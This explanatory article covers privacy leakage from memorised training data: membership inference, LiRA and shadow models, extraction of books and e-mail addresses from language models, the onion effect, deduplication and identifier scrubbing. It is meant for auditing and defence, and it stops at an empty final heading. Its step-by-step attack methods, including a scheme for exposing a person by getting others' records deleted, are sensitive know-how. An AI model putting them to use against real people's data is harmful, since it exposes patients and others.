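# Differential privacy, unlearning and data removal as responses to memorised training data

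## How training data leaks and how the vulnerable points are found

Differential privacy, machine unlearning and data removal are ways of dealing with training data that a machine-learning model has memorised. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program changes the weights in small steps until the function's outputs fit the examples in a training set. Most of what ends up in the weights is general, such as the outline of a frog or the link between a blood value and a disease, but some of it is specific to single examples. A model has memorised a training example if retraining it without that example would change its output for that example.

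Training sets contain material that people own or want kept private. If outsiders can recover it from a finished model, releasing the model releases part of the data. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (Pollock, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a model's resistance to attacks on its training data affects whether the law treats the model as anonymous.

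A hospital might train a model on its patients' records to predict who has a certain disease. Suppose one patient is 34 and has a condition that normally appears after 70. No other record in the training set resembles hers, so the model can fit it only by storing something specific to it. When her record is entered into the trained model, the model returns the right diagnosis with far more confidence than it would if her record had not been in the training set.

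An insurer who already holds her record could exploit this. A membership inference attack is a test that guesses from a model whether a given example was in its training set, and here the model's suspiciously high confidence indicates that her record was. If the hospital trained the model on all its patients, the insurer learns where she went for treatment. If it used only the participants in a study of one illness, the insurer learns that she probably has the illness. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) stresses that the attacker must already know something about the patient, and that the danger is greater the less the attacker needs to know. Its own test on models of health records used a long stretch of each patient's history, 1,024 tokens (the small units into which such models divide their input), and found no clear separation between patients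 in the training set and those outside it.

Extraction means getting a model to output text or other data from its training set. Suppose the hospital also trains a language model to draft discharge letters. If someone types the opening lines of the patient's letter and the model completes it word for word, they gain information they did not have before. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) treats membership inference as the most general form of leakage and extraction as a stronger attack. Auditors usually measure membership inference, assuming that a model that resists it also resists other forms of leakage. The evidence below suggests that this assumption is weaker for language models.

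Memorisation can also cause harm without an attacker. Knolle and colleagues found that a medical model's prediction for a record shifts substantially once that record is in the training set, enough for near-perfect membership inference on some patients. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) built on this work and found that the shift carries over to the same patient's future records, including some where the patient's health had changed. The 34-year-old might therefore get her old diagnosis again at a check-up after she has recovered.

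### Why average accuracy hides the risk

The simplest membership inference attack uses the loss, which measures how far a model's output is from the right answer. Training lowers the loss on the examples a model was trained on, so the attacker guesses that an example was in the training set if its loss is below a cut-off. To score the attack, a researcher flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training example or one the model wasn't trained on. The researcher repeats this and compares how often the attacker is right with the 50% expected from random guessing.

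Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, ran the loss attack against an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attack was right 60% of the time overall. On the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which it marks most confidently as training data, it was right only 48% of the time. On the 1% with the highest loss, it was right every time. The loss attack can therefore confidently identify pictures that were not in the training set, but it is little help in identifying those that were.

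Their thought experiment makes the same point by comparing two attacks that both have an average accuracy of 50.05%. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses blindly on everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time on each person, which makes it useless.

Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate instead, and most later work has adopted this measure. The attacker picks a cut-off strict enough that the attack wrongly labels very few outsiders, such as 1 in 1,000, as training examples. The true-positive rate is the share of actual training examples that the attack still identifies. The loss attack identified none of the CIFAR-10 classifier's training examples at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

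This measure is still an average over the training set, so it can hide points that are far more exposed than the rest. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from 2024 work by Aerni and colleagues. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the true-positive rate was 4% across the whole population but 99.9% for one point. A hospital that reported only the 4% would be telling the truth about its patients in general but badly misleading that one patient. A developer who wants to fix the problem therefore needs to know which points are vulnerable, meaning which training examples an attack can confidently identify as members or extract.

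### The likelihood-ratio attack

The standard tool for finding vulnerable points is LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues introduced. It corrects the main fault of the loss attack, which applies the same cut-off to every example. A clear photograph of a frog gets a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, but an odd photograph gets a low loss only if the model trained on it. LiRA estimates, for each example separately, what the model's output should look like with and without that example in the training data.

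1. The attacker draws many random subsets from data similar to the target's training set and trains one model of the same type on each. These are the shadow models, an idea that goes back to Shokri and colleagues (2017). The attacker arranges the subsets so that any given point is in half of them. With 256 shadow models, 128 have trained on the point and 128 have not.
2. The attacker enters the point into every shadow model and notes p, the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Because these probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, the attacker converts each into a score, log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads them into something close to a bell curve.
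3. The attacker fits two Gaussians (bell curves), one to the scores from models that trained on the point and one to the scores from models that did not. This takes only four numbers, a mean and a variance for each curve.
4. The attacker enters the point into the target model and computes its score s in the same way.
5. The attacker divides the height of the "in" curve at s by the height of the "out" curve at s. This is the likelihood ratio, Λ = p(s | in) / p(s | out).
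6. If Λ exceeds a threshold, chosen to give the desired false-positive rate, the attacker declares the point a member.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works better than a single cut-off. For the 34-year-old's record, suppose the "in" scores centre on 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and the "out" scores centre on 1 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The hospital's model gives the record a score of 5.5, which is about 119 times likelier under the "in" curve and so is strong evidence of membership. For a routine record, suppose the curves centre on 7 and 6.8, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model gives a score of 7. The model is more confident about the routine record than the unusual one, but the ratio is only 1.02, so the attacker learns almost nothing about whether the routine record was in the training data.

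A theorem of statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that no test beats the likelihood ratio at a given false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates that ideal, since it reduces the whole model to one score and assumes bell curves. It is still a large step up, as Carlini and colleagues' comparison shows:

| Training data | Loss attack: average accuracy | Loss attack: true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | LiRA: average accuracy | LiRA: true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
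|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 63.8% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 78.0% | 0.0% | 82.6% | 27.6% |
| WikiText-103 (text) | 50.0% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 1.4% |

On CIFAR-100 the two attacks are within five points of each other in average accuracy, but one identifies more than a quarter of the training set and the other identifies none of it.

The reliability of a positive result also depends on what share of the candidates are members. If LiRA's CIFAR-10 figures are applied to 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the training set, the attack flags 84 members and 99 outsiders, so a flag is wrong more often than right. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) with a much stricter threshold, set for one false positive in 100,000. They derived the threshold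 from shadow models alone, since a real attacker cannot tune it on the target's own training data. When members made up 1% of the candidates, 95% of the flags were correct against a classifier trained in the ordinary way. Against one trained with stronger measures to prevent overfitting (fitting the training set much more closely than new data), 67% were correct, and this figure varied widely from model to model.

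LiRA's other drawback is how much computation it needs. Carlini and colleagues took six minutes to train a CIFAR-10 model, so training 256 takes about a day on one machine. The same shadow models can be used to test every point in the data set, and a variant that trains only "out" models needs less computation and loses at most a fifth of the true-positive rate. But a developer whose model takes a week to train will not train it 256 more times, let alone after every design change.

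### Finding vulnerable points without shadow models

Pollock and colleagues use a record of each training example's loss after every epoch, or pass through the data, which they call a loss trace. The developer already has access to these losses. In CIFAR-10, an ordinary frog image has a high loss for a few epochs and then almost none, but one oddly coloured frog kept a fairly high loss until about epoch 70 of 100, when the network memorised it. By the end of training the two losses look the same, though their traces differ.

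Their score, LT-IQR (loss trace interquartile range), measures that difference. It is the value three quarters of the way up the sorted list of an example's 100 losses, minus the value a quarter of the way up. For the ordinary frog, both values are close to zero, and so is the score. For the late-memorised frog, the lower value is small and the upper one is large, so the score is high.

To check the ranking, the researchers trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and ran LiRA on it with 256 shadow models. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, LiRA flagged 2,435 of the images as vulnerable. LT-IQR ranked the images without using those results. LiRA had flagged 92% of the 250 images (the top 1%) that LT-IQR ranked highest, compared with 21% when images were ranked by final loss. LT-IQR's precision fell to 76% for the top 5%, which still included only 39% of the vulnerable images because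 there were so many of them. Recording the losses added no measurable time to training, except when they had to be calculated separately, which added about 20% at worst.

Other summaries of the loss trace did about as well as the interquartile range. Average loss over all epochs, for example, reached 91%. The useful information seems to be in the trace itself, and several summaries capture it well.

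Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, come at the problem from theory. They begin with linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of a record's features, and they work out how much a record's squared error drops when the record joins the training set. That drop is the signal that LiRA picks up. To first order, its average size is

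gap ≈ 2ε²h / (n − p)

Here n is the number of training records and p is the number of features. The leverage h measures how far the record's features lie from those of typical records, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. The error ε is the distance between the record's actual answer and the answer the true relation in the data would give.

The two quantities multiply, so a point leaks most when both are large. Leverage matters because a record far from all the others has no neighbours to constrain the model there, and the fit moves easily towards it. The error determines how far the fit has to move, so an unusual patient whose outcome matches the general pattern changes it little. With n − p = 1,000, a typical record with h = 10 and ε = 1 has a gap of 0.02, while one with h = 40 and ε = 3 has a gap of 0.72, 36 times larger. The formula also has n in the denominator, so each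 person's exposure shrinks as the data set grows.

This result, that badly fitted outliers leak most, is compatible with one of Pollock and colleagues' findings, although the two seem to clash. Among outliers, which they defined as points with a high loss early in training, LiRA could identify 29% of those the network ended up fitting well but only 12% of those it still fitted badly, compared with a baseline of 5% for average points. The results are compatible because ε describes how badly the general pattern fits a point, not the loss at the end of training. In linear regression, the error that remains after training equals the error the model would have made without the point, multiplied by one minus the point's leverage (between 0 and 1) within the training set. With leverage 0.9, an error of 10 shrinks to 1, so the finished model seems to fit the point well because it has memorised it.

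No exact formula exists for neural networks, but their last layer is usually linear, so Dorseuil and colleagues apply the same reasoning there. For regression, one of their two versions of the score is 2e²h/(1 − h), where e is now the error left after training and h is the leverage within the training set. This score understates the most extreme cases, giving 18 for the point just described when the true gap is 99. The error matters less for ranking, since such a point still ranks near the top.

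They compared the ranking with one from LiRA using 200 shadow models, measuring the share of LiRA's 1% most exposed points that appeared in the score's top 5%. On CIFAR-10 the share was 63%, against 54% for a ranking by training loss. On a set of blood-cell images it was 90% against 74%, and on CIFAR-100 only 37% against 24%. Training loss did slightly better in one of the eight settings, a small classifier on top of a frozen language model. Computing the scores took between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the time needed to train the shadow models.

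These percentages are not directly comparable with the 92% for LT-IQR, because Pollock and colleagues predicted which points LiRA flags in one model, while Dorseuil and colleagues predicted which points LiRA identifies most reliably across many training runs. LT-IQR requires a developer to have saved the losses during training. The leverage score needs only the finished model and its training data, so it is the one to use on a model that has already been trained.

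### Language models

These methods are hard to apply to large language models because training even one costs too much to repeat. Researchers mostly used attacks without shadow models instead, and these often did no better than guessing. Several papers reported good results, but many of them had used older text as members and newer text as non-members, so the attacks may only have been distinguishing old text from new.

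In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of between 10 million and 1 billion weights on subsets of C4, a large collection of web text, and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random training text above a random text left out of training, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When each text passed through training once, as is common in large runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.55. The attack worked better with repetition. When a smaller model made two passes through half the data, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

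Strong membership inference attacks work on language models, but only weakly under ordinary training conditions. Work from 2026 does not overturn this. Jebreel and Sánchez, surveying earlier studies, report that attacks are also weakened on fine-tuned language models such as BERT. The 2025 result is limited because its models were small compared with those companies now sell, and because AUC is an average. Carlini and colleagues' objection to accuracy therefore applies to AUC too, since a model with an AUC of 0.55 may still expose a handful of texts completely.

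Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between the texts that membership inference identifies and those that can be extracted. This is evidence against using membership inference as a stand-in for every other kind of leakage. A language model developer who wants a list of exposed passages has to test for extraction directly.

The usual test is to take 100 tokens of text known to be in the training set, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. If it does, the passage goes on the list. A passage that fails may still be memorised, because it may come out with a different prompt or with a few words changed. Some developers also plant canaries, which are invented records added to the training data to measure later how strongly the model has memorised them. The hospital could add the letter of a patient who does not exist. Canaries allow a controlled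 measurement, but they can't establish how vulnerable any real record is, because, as Jälkö and colleagues note, real examples may be more or less vulnerable than the planted ones.

Training data can still be extracted from commercial products. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in 2025, mostly with books that an openly available model was already known to have memorised. Two of the four reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of one novel, nearly word for word, when simply asked to continue the text. Most of the other experiments yielded 10% of a book or less. Memorisation at that scale appears to be concentrated in particular works, as the image experiments show for particular pictures.

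### What a list of vulnerable points depends on

Experiments suggest that a record's vulnerability depends heavily on the data set and the attack. With the same network and the same attack, Pollock and colleagues found 9.7% of the training points vulnerable on CIFAR-10 and 24% on CIFAR-100. LiRA missed 7% of the points that at least one of three strong attacks identified, and it found fewer than half as many points with 16 shadow models as with 256.

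Which training points an attack flags depends on the threshold and on the random seed used to train the model. Jebreel and Sánchez trained the same classifier twelve times, changing only the seed, and ran the membership inference attack LiRA each time at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. About half of the points flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. Across all twelve runs the attack flagged 4,833 different images, but only 367 of them (7.6%) every time. At a looser threshold of 1 in 1,000, the number flagged at least once rose to 18,132 out of 50,000. A developer who removes the points flagged in a single run is removing some that were flagged only because of that run's seed.

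The rankings behind those flags were more consistent across runs. When the researchers ranked all images by how strongly LiRA separated the "in" and "out" cases, the rankings from different runs agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Points that dropped out of the top 1% in some run mostly stayed within the top 6%. It therefore makes more sense to take more points from the top of the ranking, or to combine several runs, than to rely on a hard threshold. LT-IQR also lends itself to this approach because it has no natural cut-off.

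The list also depends on how the developer trains the model. In the same study, stronger measures against overfitting cut LiRA's true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 10.3% to 2.7%, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and raised test accuracy from 93.6% to 94.1%. Starting from a network already trained on other images cut the true-positive rate to 0.5% and raised accuracy to 97.0%. These steps carry no formal guarantee, but a developer should probably take them before drawing up any list.

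The measurement itself can be misleading because researchers normally draw the training sets of all their shadow models from one fixed pool, using half the pool for each model. The sets overlap, so the models resemble each other more than independent ones would, and the two bell curves come out too narrow. Jälkö and colleagues show that this alone can make a point with a true AUC of 0.84 appear to have an AUC of 0.92, and they offer a correction that needs no extra computing.

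A developer with a reasonable list of vulnerable points can respond in three ways. Removal means deleting the listed points and retraining the model from scratch, but other points then become vulnerable, which is called the onion effect. Unlearning means changing the trained model so that it resembles one that never trained on the listed points. Checking the result requires attacks adapted to unlearned models. Retraining with differential privacy guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the model, whether or not it is on the list.

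## Removing data and training the model again

The most direct response to a list of vulnerable points is to delete them and train the model again from scratch. The deleted points then have no influence of their own on the new model. If the hospital deletes the 34-year-old's record and retrains, it gets the kind of model it would have had if she had never been a patient. Her score under the likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, then comes from the "out" curve, so the attack has nothing to detect. The hospital has to delete every copy of the record, including any letter that quotes it, and retraining doesn't affect copies of the old model that outsiders already hold.

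The same retraining can leave other patients worse off, because a record's vulnerability depends on the records around it. Suppose the hospital's model is a linear regression in which one weight applies only to patients who fell ill before the age of 40, and the training set contains two of them. The fitted weight is close to the average of the values that would fit each record alone, so each record determines about half of it. If the hospital deletes the 34-year-old's record and retrains, the other patient's record determines the weight alone. Its leverage rises from about a half to 1, so the model reproduces that patient's outcome exactly and the record becomes much easier to detect.

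### The onion effect in image classifiers

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters in neural networks. Their main experiment used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

1. They trained 200,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the images. One classifier took 16 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), and the whole run took about 1,000 GPU-hours.
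2. They ran LiRA on the classifiers and recorded, for each image, how often the attack was right about whether the image had been in the training half.
3. They deleted the 5,000 images on which the attack did best, a tenth of the data set. Most were outliers, such as untypical pictures, and some had the wrong label.
4. They trained a new set of classifiers on random halves of the remaining 45,000 images and ran the attack again.

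The researchers compared the outcome with the result they would expect if deletion had not changed the risk to the remaining images. To calculate this, they counted the attack's successes against the original classifiers on only the 45,000 safer images. All the rates below are for a false-positive rate of 0.01%, meaning that the attack mistakes one in 10,000 images outside the training set for training images.

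| Images in the data set | Images counted | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| All 50,000 | The 45,000 safer ones (the expected result of deletion) | 0.1% |
| The 45,000 safer ones | The 45,000 safer ones (the actual result) | 0.6% |

At a true-positive rate of 1.5%, the attack identifies 375 of the 25,000 images used to train a classifier. Only about 23 of those come from the safer group, so deleting the more vulnerable group should have solved most of the problem. After the deletion and retraining, however, the attack identified about 135 images from the group that had looked safe. The true-positive rate fell by a factor of 2.5, while the researchers had expected a factor of 15. On CIFAR-100, it also fell by much less than the factor of 5 they had expected. Carlini and colleagues call this the onion effect, because removing one layer of vulnerable points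 exposes the next.

Classifiers trained on the reduced data set were at most two percentage points less accurate than those trained on all of it, and part of that loss may come from having 10% less data. The figure is an average over a test set of mostly ordinary pictures. Theoretical work by Feldman (2020), which Carlini and colleagues cite, shows that when data contain many rare kinds of example, a model may have to memorise the few examples of each kind to do well on similar ones later. If the hospital deletes the 34-year-old's record, any loss of accuracy affects the next young patient with the same condition and hardly changes the average. Deleting a mislabelled picture probably does no harm. A developer should therefore look through the list before deleting anything, since it contains both errors and rare but genuine cases.

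Even at face value, this is a worse trade-off than the measures against overfitting that Jebreel and Sánchez tested. Those measures reduced leakage by a larger factor without any loss of accuracy, although the leakage was measured at a looser false-positive rate.

### Why other images become vulnerable

Noise in the ranking did not cause the onion effect. A noisy ranking would have missed some vulnerable images in the first round, and these would have turned up in the second. But when the researchers ranked the images twice, with two separate sets of 100,000 classifiers, the scores had a correlation of 0.9998, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most vulnerable images were the same. The smaller data set did not cause the effect either. When the researchers instead deleted 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 that were hardest to attack, the attack worked about as well as on the full data set.

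Another possible explanation was that a network has limited room for memorising, so deleting memorised images frees room for others. The researchers replaced the deleted images with 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, which a network can fit only by memorising. These should have used up the freed room, but the remaining CIFAR-10 images were as exposed as they were without the replacements. The effect also persisted after the researchers removed 5,275 duplicate images from the data set.

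For a developer, the most useful of these checks compared deleting images in stages with deleting them all at once. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers deleted 100 images and ranked the rest again. The result was almost the same as from deleting 5,000 at once, and more than 80% of the deleted images were the same.

They favour the explanation that ordinary points become outliers once more extreme outliers are gone. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, behaves like this because of how it is built. It separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from both, and only the training examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, determine where it goes. The finished model therefore leaks information about those examples. If the developer deletes them, the next nearest examples become the support vectors.

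Neural networks have no such explicit list, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the images that shield a target. For each other image, they measured how well LiRA did on the target in the classifiers whose training half lacked that image. If it did better than usual, the missing image had been shielding the target. This step needed no new training. They then deleted the 25 images with the strongest shielding effect on each target and trained again. The table gives the attack's average success rate, where 50% is guessing.

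| Ten target images | Before | After deleting 25 images per target |
|---|---|---|
| Those that the main experiment had exposed most | 71% | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 67% | 71% |
| Chosen from the safest | 51% | 57% |

For the images in the top row, deleting all 5,000 outliers had raised the success rate to 90%, so 25 deletions produced more than half of the rise. The onion effect is therefore mostly local. A vulnerable image shields a few others that resemble it, which is also why random pictures from CIFAR-100 shielded nothing. The effect also varies a great deal between images. Deleting neighbours had little effect on randomly chosen images or on most of the safest ones.

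An audit applies to one data set and one model, so a patient's low risk score may no longer hold after other patients withdraw their records. The patients most likely to withdraw are those an audit has shown to be at risk, and removing their records is what exposes others.

Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker could deliberately expose a particular person by getting other people's records deleted. A law that obliges a company to honour deletion requests would help the attacker. Carlini and colleagues' experiment shows that the deletions would work, but they did not carry out such a scheme. The attacker would have to identify the records that shield the target, which took the researchers 200,000 classifiers, and then get them deleted. The attacker would also gain little if the target was safe to begin with. Even in the worst case among the safest images, the attack was right only about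 60% of the time. The risk is greater for people who are already close to being identifiable.

### Removing e-mail addresses from a language model

The image experiments measured membership inference, but extraction matters more for a language model. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) looked for the onion effect in extraction in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an openly available model with 1.5 billion weights, by training it further on a smaller data set of Wikipedia articles. Into these articles they had inserted real e-mail addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a bankrupt energy company's messages. Each address appeared once, so repetition could not explain any leak, and the researchers checked that the original model did not already produce the addresses.

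To extract addresses, the researchers gave the model 25,000 prompts, each made of ten tokens of random web text. The model continued each prompt for 256 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token (greedy decoding). The researchers then used a search pattern to find every address in the output that was also in the training data. They deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again on what was left, and repeated the test with the same prompts. The deleted addresses no longer appeared in the output, but others did. After four rounds of deletion and retraining, the prompts produced no addresses from the training data.

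This shows that the layers can run out when measured by one fixed test. The final model may still have memorised addresses that the test missed, since the researchers used the same prompts to choose what to delete and to check the result. An attacker would use other prompts and settings. When Borkar and colleagues let the model choose at random among the 40 most likely next tokens (top-k sampling, which commercial services often use), the same number of prompts produced up to 800 times as many addresses as with greedy decoding. A developer who stops when the test finds nothing should at least run a different test before drawing any conclusion.

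Borkar and colleagues suggest that the newly exposed addresses had been close to being extracted all along. Their evidence is that the original model already assigned those addresses a higher probability than the ones that were never extracted, and about the same probability as the ones extracted first.

Their control experiments leave the cause of the new leaks less certain than in the image work. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses instead of the extracted ones also exposed new addresses, whereas random deletion had changed almost nothing on CIFAR-10. The researchers did rule out one kind of chance by training five more models on the full data and showing that the models trained after a deletion revealed more distinct addresses. But those five models had the same starting weights and saw the data in the same order, so they differed only through small irregularities in GPU calculations.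 Deleting a tenth of the addresses is a bigger disturbance because it changes the content of many training steps, and this may have caused some of the new leaks, rather than the loss of particular neighbours. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over many thousands of models, which is too expensive with a large language model.

Adding addresses had a larger effect than removing them. Borkar and colleagues built ten data sets containing 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the addresses, each including all the addresses in the previous one, and fine-tuned a model on each. With top-k sampling, the model trained on half of the addresses leaked 57, and the model trained on all of them leaked 283, about five times as many. Adding addresses also increased leaks of those already included. Addresses in the first tenth leaked more than seven times as often when the model had trained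 on the full set as when it had trained on that tenth alone. In 41 of 45 such comparisons, the same group of addresses leaked more from the model trained on more addresses.

Part of the reason seems to be that similar text helps a model reproduce an address. Training on one John's address, for example, can apparently help it reproduce another John's. In a related experiment, the researchers found 177 addresses that the model could not produce shortly after training on them but could produce later. When they removed text that overlapped with the names in those addresses from the later training data, the model could produce only 10 of them.

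The two results are hard to combine. If similar addresses help the model to reproduce one another, removing some ought to protect the rest, and overall it probably does, since the model with fewer addresses leaked fewer. But removing other addresses can raise or lower the risk to any single one that remains, and the developer can't tell which in advance. People who ask for their addresses to be removed will get what they asked for, but the developer can't assure the others that their risk won't rise.

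### Deduplication

A developer can remove certain kinds of data before training instead of deleting points that an attack has flagged. For language models, the most common method is deduplication, which removes repeated text, usually in up to three stages.

- Exact copies. A program computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each document and keeps one document for each fingerprint.
- Near-copies. The program breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and uses an algorithm called MinHash to turn them into a compact signature. Similar documents tend to get similar signatures, so the program needs to compare only those whose signatures match. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee and colleagues (2021) counted two such documents as duplicates if their edit similarity, a measure of how few changes turn one into the other, was above 0.8. This catches web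 pages that are identical except for a name or a date.
- Repeated passages. The program lists the text from every position to the end, sorts the list alphabetically and looks at neighbouring entries. Any passage that occurs twice in the data now begins two adjacent entries, so one pass through this list, known as a suffix array, finds every repetition longer than a chosen length, such as 50 tokens.

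Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated text from several models without a prompt and counted how often passages from the training data appeared in it. A passage that occurred ten times in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once, whereas an ordinary statistical model of text would produce it ten times as often.

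They then compared two models of 1.5 billion weights, one trained on the web collection C4 and one on a version of C4 without repeated passages. In a million samples from each, the ordinary model produced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data and the deduplicated model produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. Removing repetitions did not make the model worse at predicting text. Few privacy measures reduce leakage this much without making the model less useful, so developers have little reason not to deduplicate.

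An attacker can still identify training data in the text that a deduplicated model generates. One way is to compare how predictable the text is to that model and to another language model. This test had an AUC of 0.88 on the ordinary model and 0.87 on the deduplicated one. Kandpal and colleagues also report that such tests do little better than chance on passages that occur only once. That is true of the AUC, but at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 the same test still identified 10% of those passages, a hundred times the rate of random guessing.

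#### What deduplication misses

How well deduplication works depends on what counts as a duplicate. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that deduplication reduced memorisation of passages that occurred up to about 100 times in the original data but did not help with those that occurred more often. This is probably because passages with more copies also have more slightly different copies, which deduplication misses. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), counted such near-copies in The Pile, a large open collection of text. About 10% of the repeated sequences they sampled had more near-copies than exact copies, and their search could undercount near-copies but not overcount them. A near-copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one, according to the summary of their work in *Merlin*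 (2026), so removing only exact copies leaves much of the effect of duplication in place.

The benefit of deduplication also varies. Biderman and colleagues, in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), found that models trained on a deduplicated copy of The Pile memorised only slightly less than those trained on the original. They attribute this to the deduplicated models going through their data one and a half times, which brought back some of the repetition. The twentyfold reduction that Kandpal and colleagues found is for text that models produce unprompted, where frequent repetition matters most. It would be unwise to expect the same reduction against an attacker who already has half of a document and asks for the rest.

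#### Why the remaining copy can become more exposed

Deduplication makes extraction harder but can make membership inference easier. When Carlini and colleagues removed the duplicates from CIFAR-10, some of the remaining images became much easier to attack. For the five images with the largest increase, deleting one or two duplicates of each explained the whole change, raising the attack's success rate by 21 percentage points on average. While both copies are in the data, a model trained without one of them still learns the picture from the other, so there is little difference for the attack to detect. Once one copy is removed, the model's behaviour on that picture depends on the other alone.

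How removing a duplicate affects a person's privacy depends on whose data the copies are. If the hospital's data contain the same patient's record twice, an audit that leaves out one copy at a time will understate her risk. The insurer wants to know whether she is in the data at all, which means telling a model trained on two copies from a model trained on none, and Carlini and colleagues point out that this is easier than telling one copy from none. Removing the extra copy therefore makes her safer, even though her audit score gets worse. But if the two records belong to two nearly identical patients, each record makes the other harder to detect, and removing one exposes the patient who stays. This is the onion effect again, and it will happen more often the more loosely a program defines duplicates.

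Deduplication is still useful to a developer who plans to use differential privacy, because the guarantee covers a single record and is weaker for text repeated across several. However, deduplication does little for personal details that recur in different contexts, such as a name in fifty unrelated documents. One remedy is to search for the repeated details themselves. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) did this in fine-tuning experiments on e-mails, removing message headers that contained repeated addresses and keeping the body of each message. More often, developers remove personal details whether or not they recur.

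### Scrubbing personal identifiers

Scrubbing means finding personal identifiers (PII) in the training text and replacing them. Simple patterns can find anything with a fixed format, such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers. Names and places need a tagger, a smaller model trained on labelled text to mark words by type, such as person, organisation or date. The scrubber runs the tagger on each sentence and replaces each identifier with a neutral placeholder. Some scrubbers instead use a label such as "name" or give each person a consistent pseudonym. Both keep the text more useful, but consistent pseudonyms let an attacker link all the sentences about the same person.

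Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with and without scrubbing. Their three attacks differed in what the attacker knows. In extraction, the attacker knows nothing and samples about 4 million tokens from the model. In reconstruction, the attacker has a sentence with the name blanked out and tries to fill it in. In inference, the attacker also has a list of 100 candidates that includes the right name.

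| Measure | Ordinary model | Model trained on scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of identifiers extracted | 23% | 0% |
| Names reconstructed correctly | 18% | 0% |
| Right name chosen from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% |
| Membership inference on sentences (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The zeros in the table are an optimistic measure of how well scrubbing prevents the theft of names, because the researchers lacked labelled data and used the same taggers to scrub the text and to look for leaks afterwards. An identifier that the taggers missed stayed in the training data, and if the model later reproduced it, the taggers would probably have missed it again. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that scrubbing can't be complete, and cite a tagger for clinical text that found 97% of names but only 80% of care-unit numbers. At 97%, a tagger would miss 30,000 names in a set of hospital letters containing a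 million.

Taggers do worse on text that isn't prose. In *RedactionBench* (2026), on a scale from 0 to 1, a detector released by OpenAI averaged 0.62 on code, 0.47 on files and 0.23 on system logs. A widely available medical detector averaged 0.26, 0.37 and 0.17. Logs and configuration files are common in the data that companies use for coding models, and they contain many user names and addresses.

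The membership result, an AUC of 0.82, means that an attacker can often still tell that a sentence was in the training data after the scrubber has removed every name from it, because the rest of the sentence is distinctive. The 34-year-old's record, for example, stands out because of her age and disease rather than her name, and a scrubber leaves both in place. Lukas and colleagues cite estimates that gender, date of birth and postal code together identify between 63% and 87% of the US population. They add that no publicly available tagger marks descriptions of someone's appearance.

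Scrubbing also makes a model worse at predicting text. Lukas and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. The ordinary model scored 9 and the scrubbed model 16. The ordinary model scored 14 when the researchers masked the identifiers in its output, so most of the difference comes from names, which a scrubbed model cannot predict. Whether the loss matters depends on the task. A model that drafts medical letters can do without the names of patients in its training data, but one that answers questions about court cases may need to know who the parties were.

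### What recent open models did

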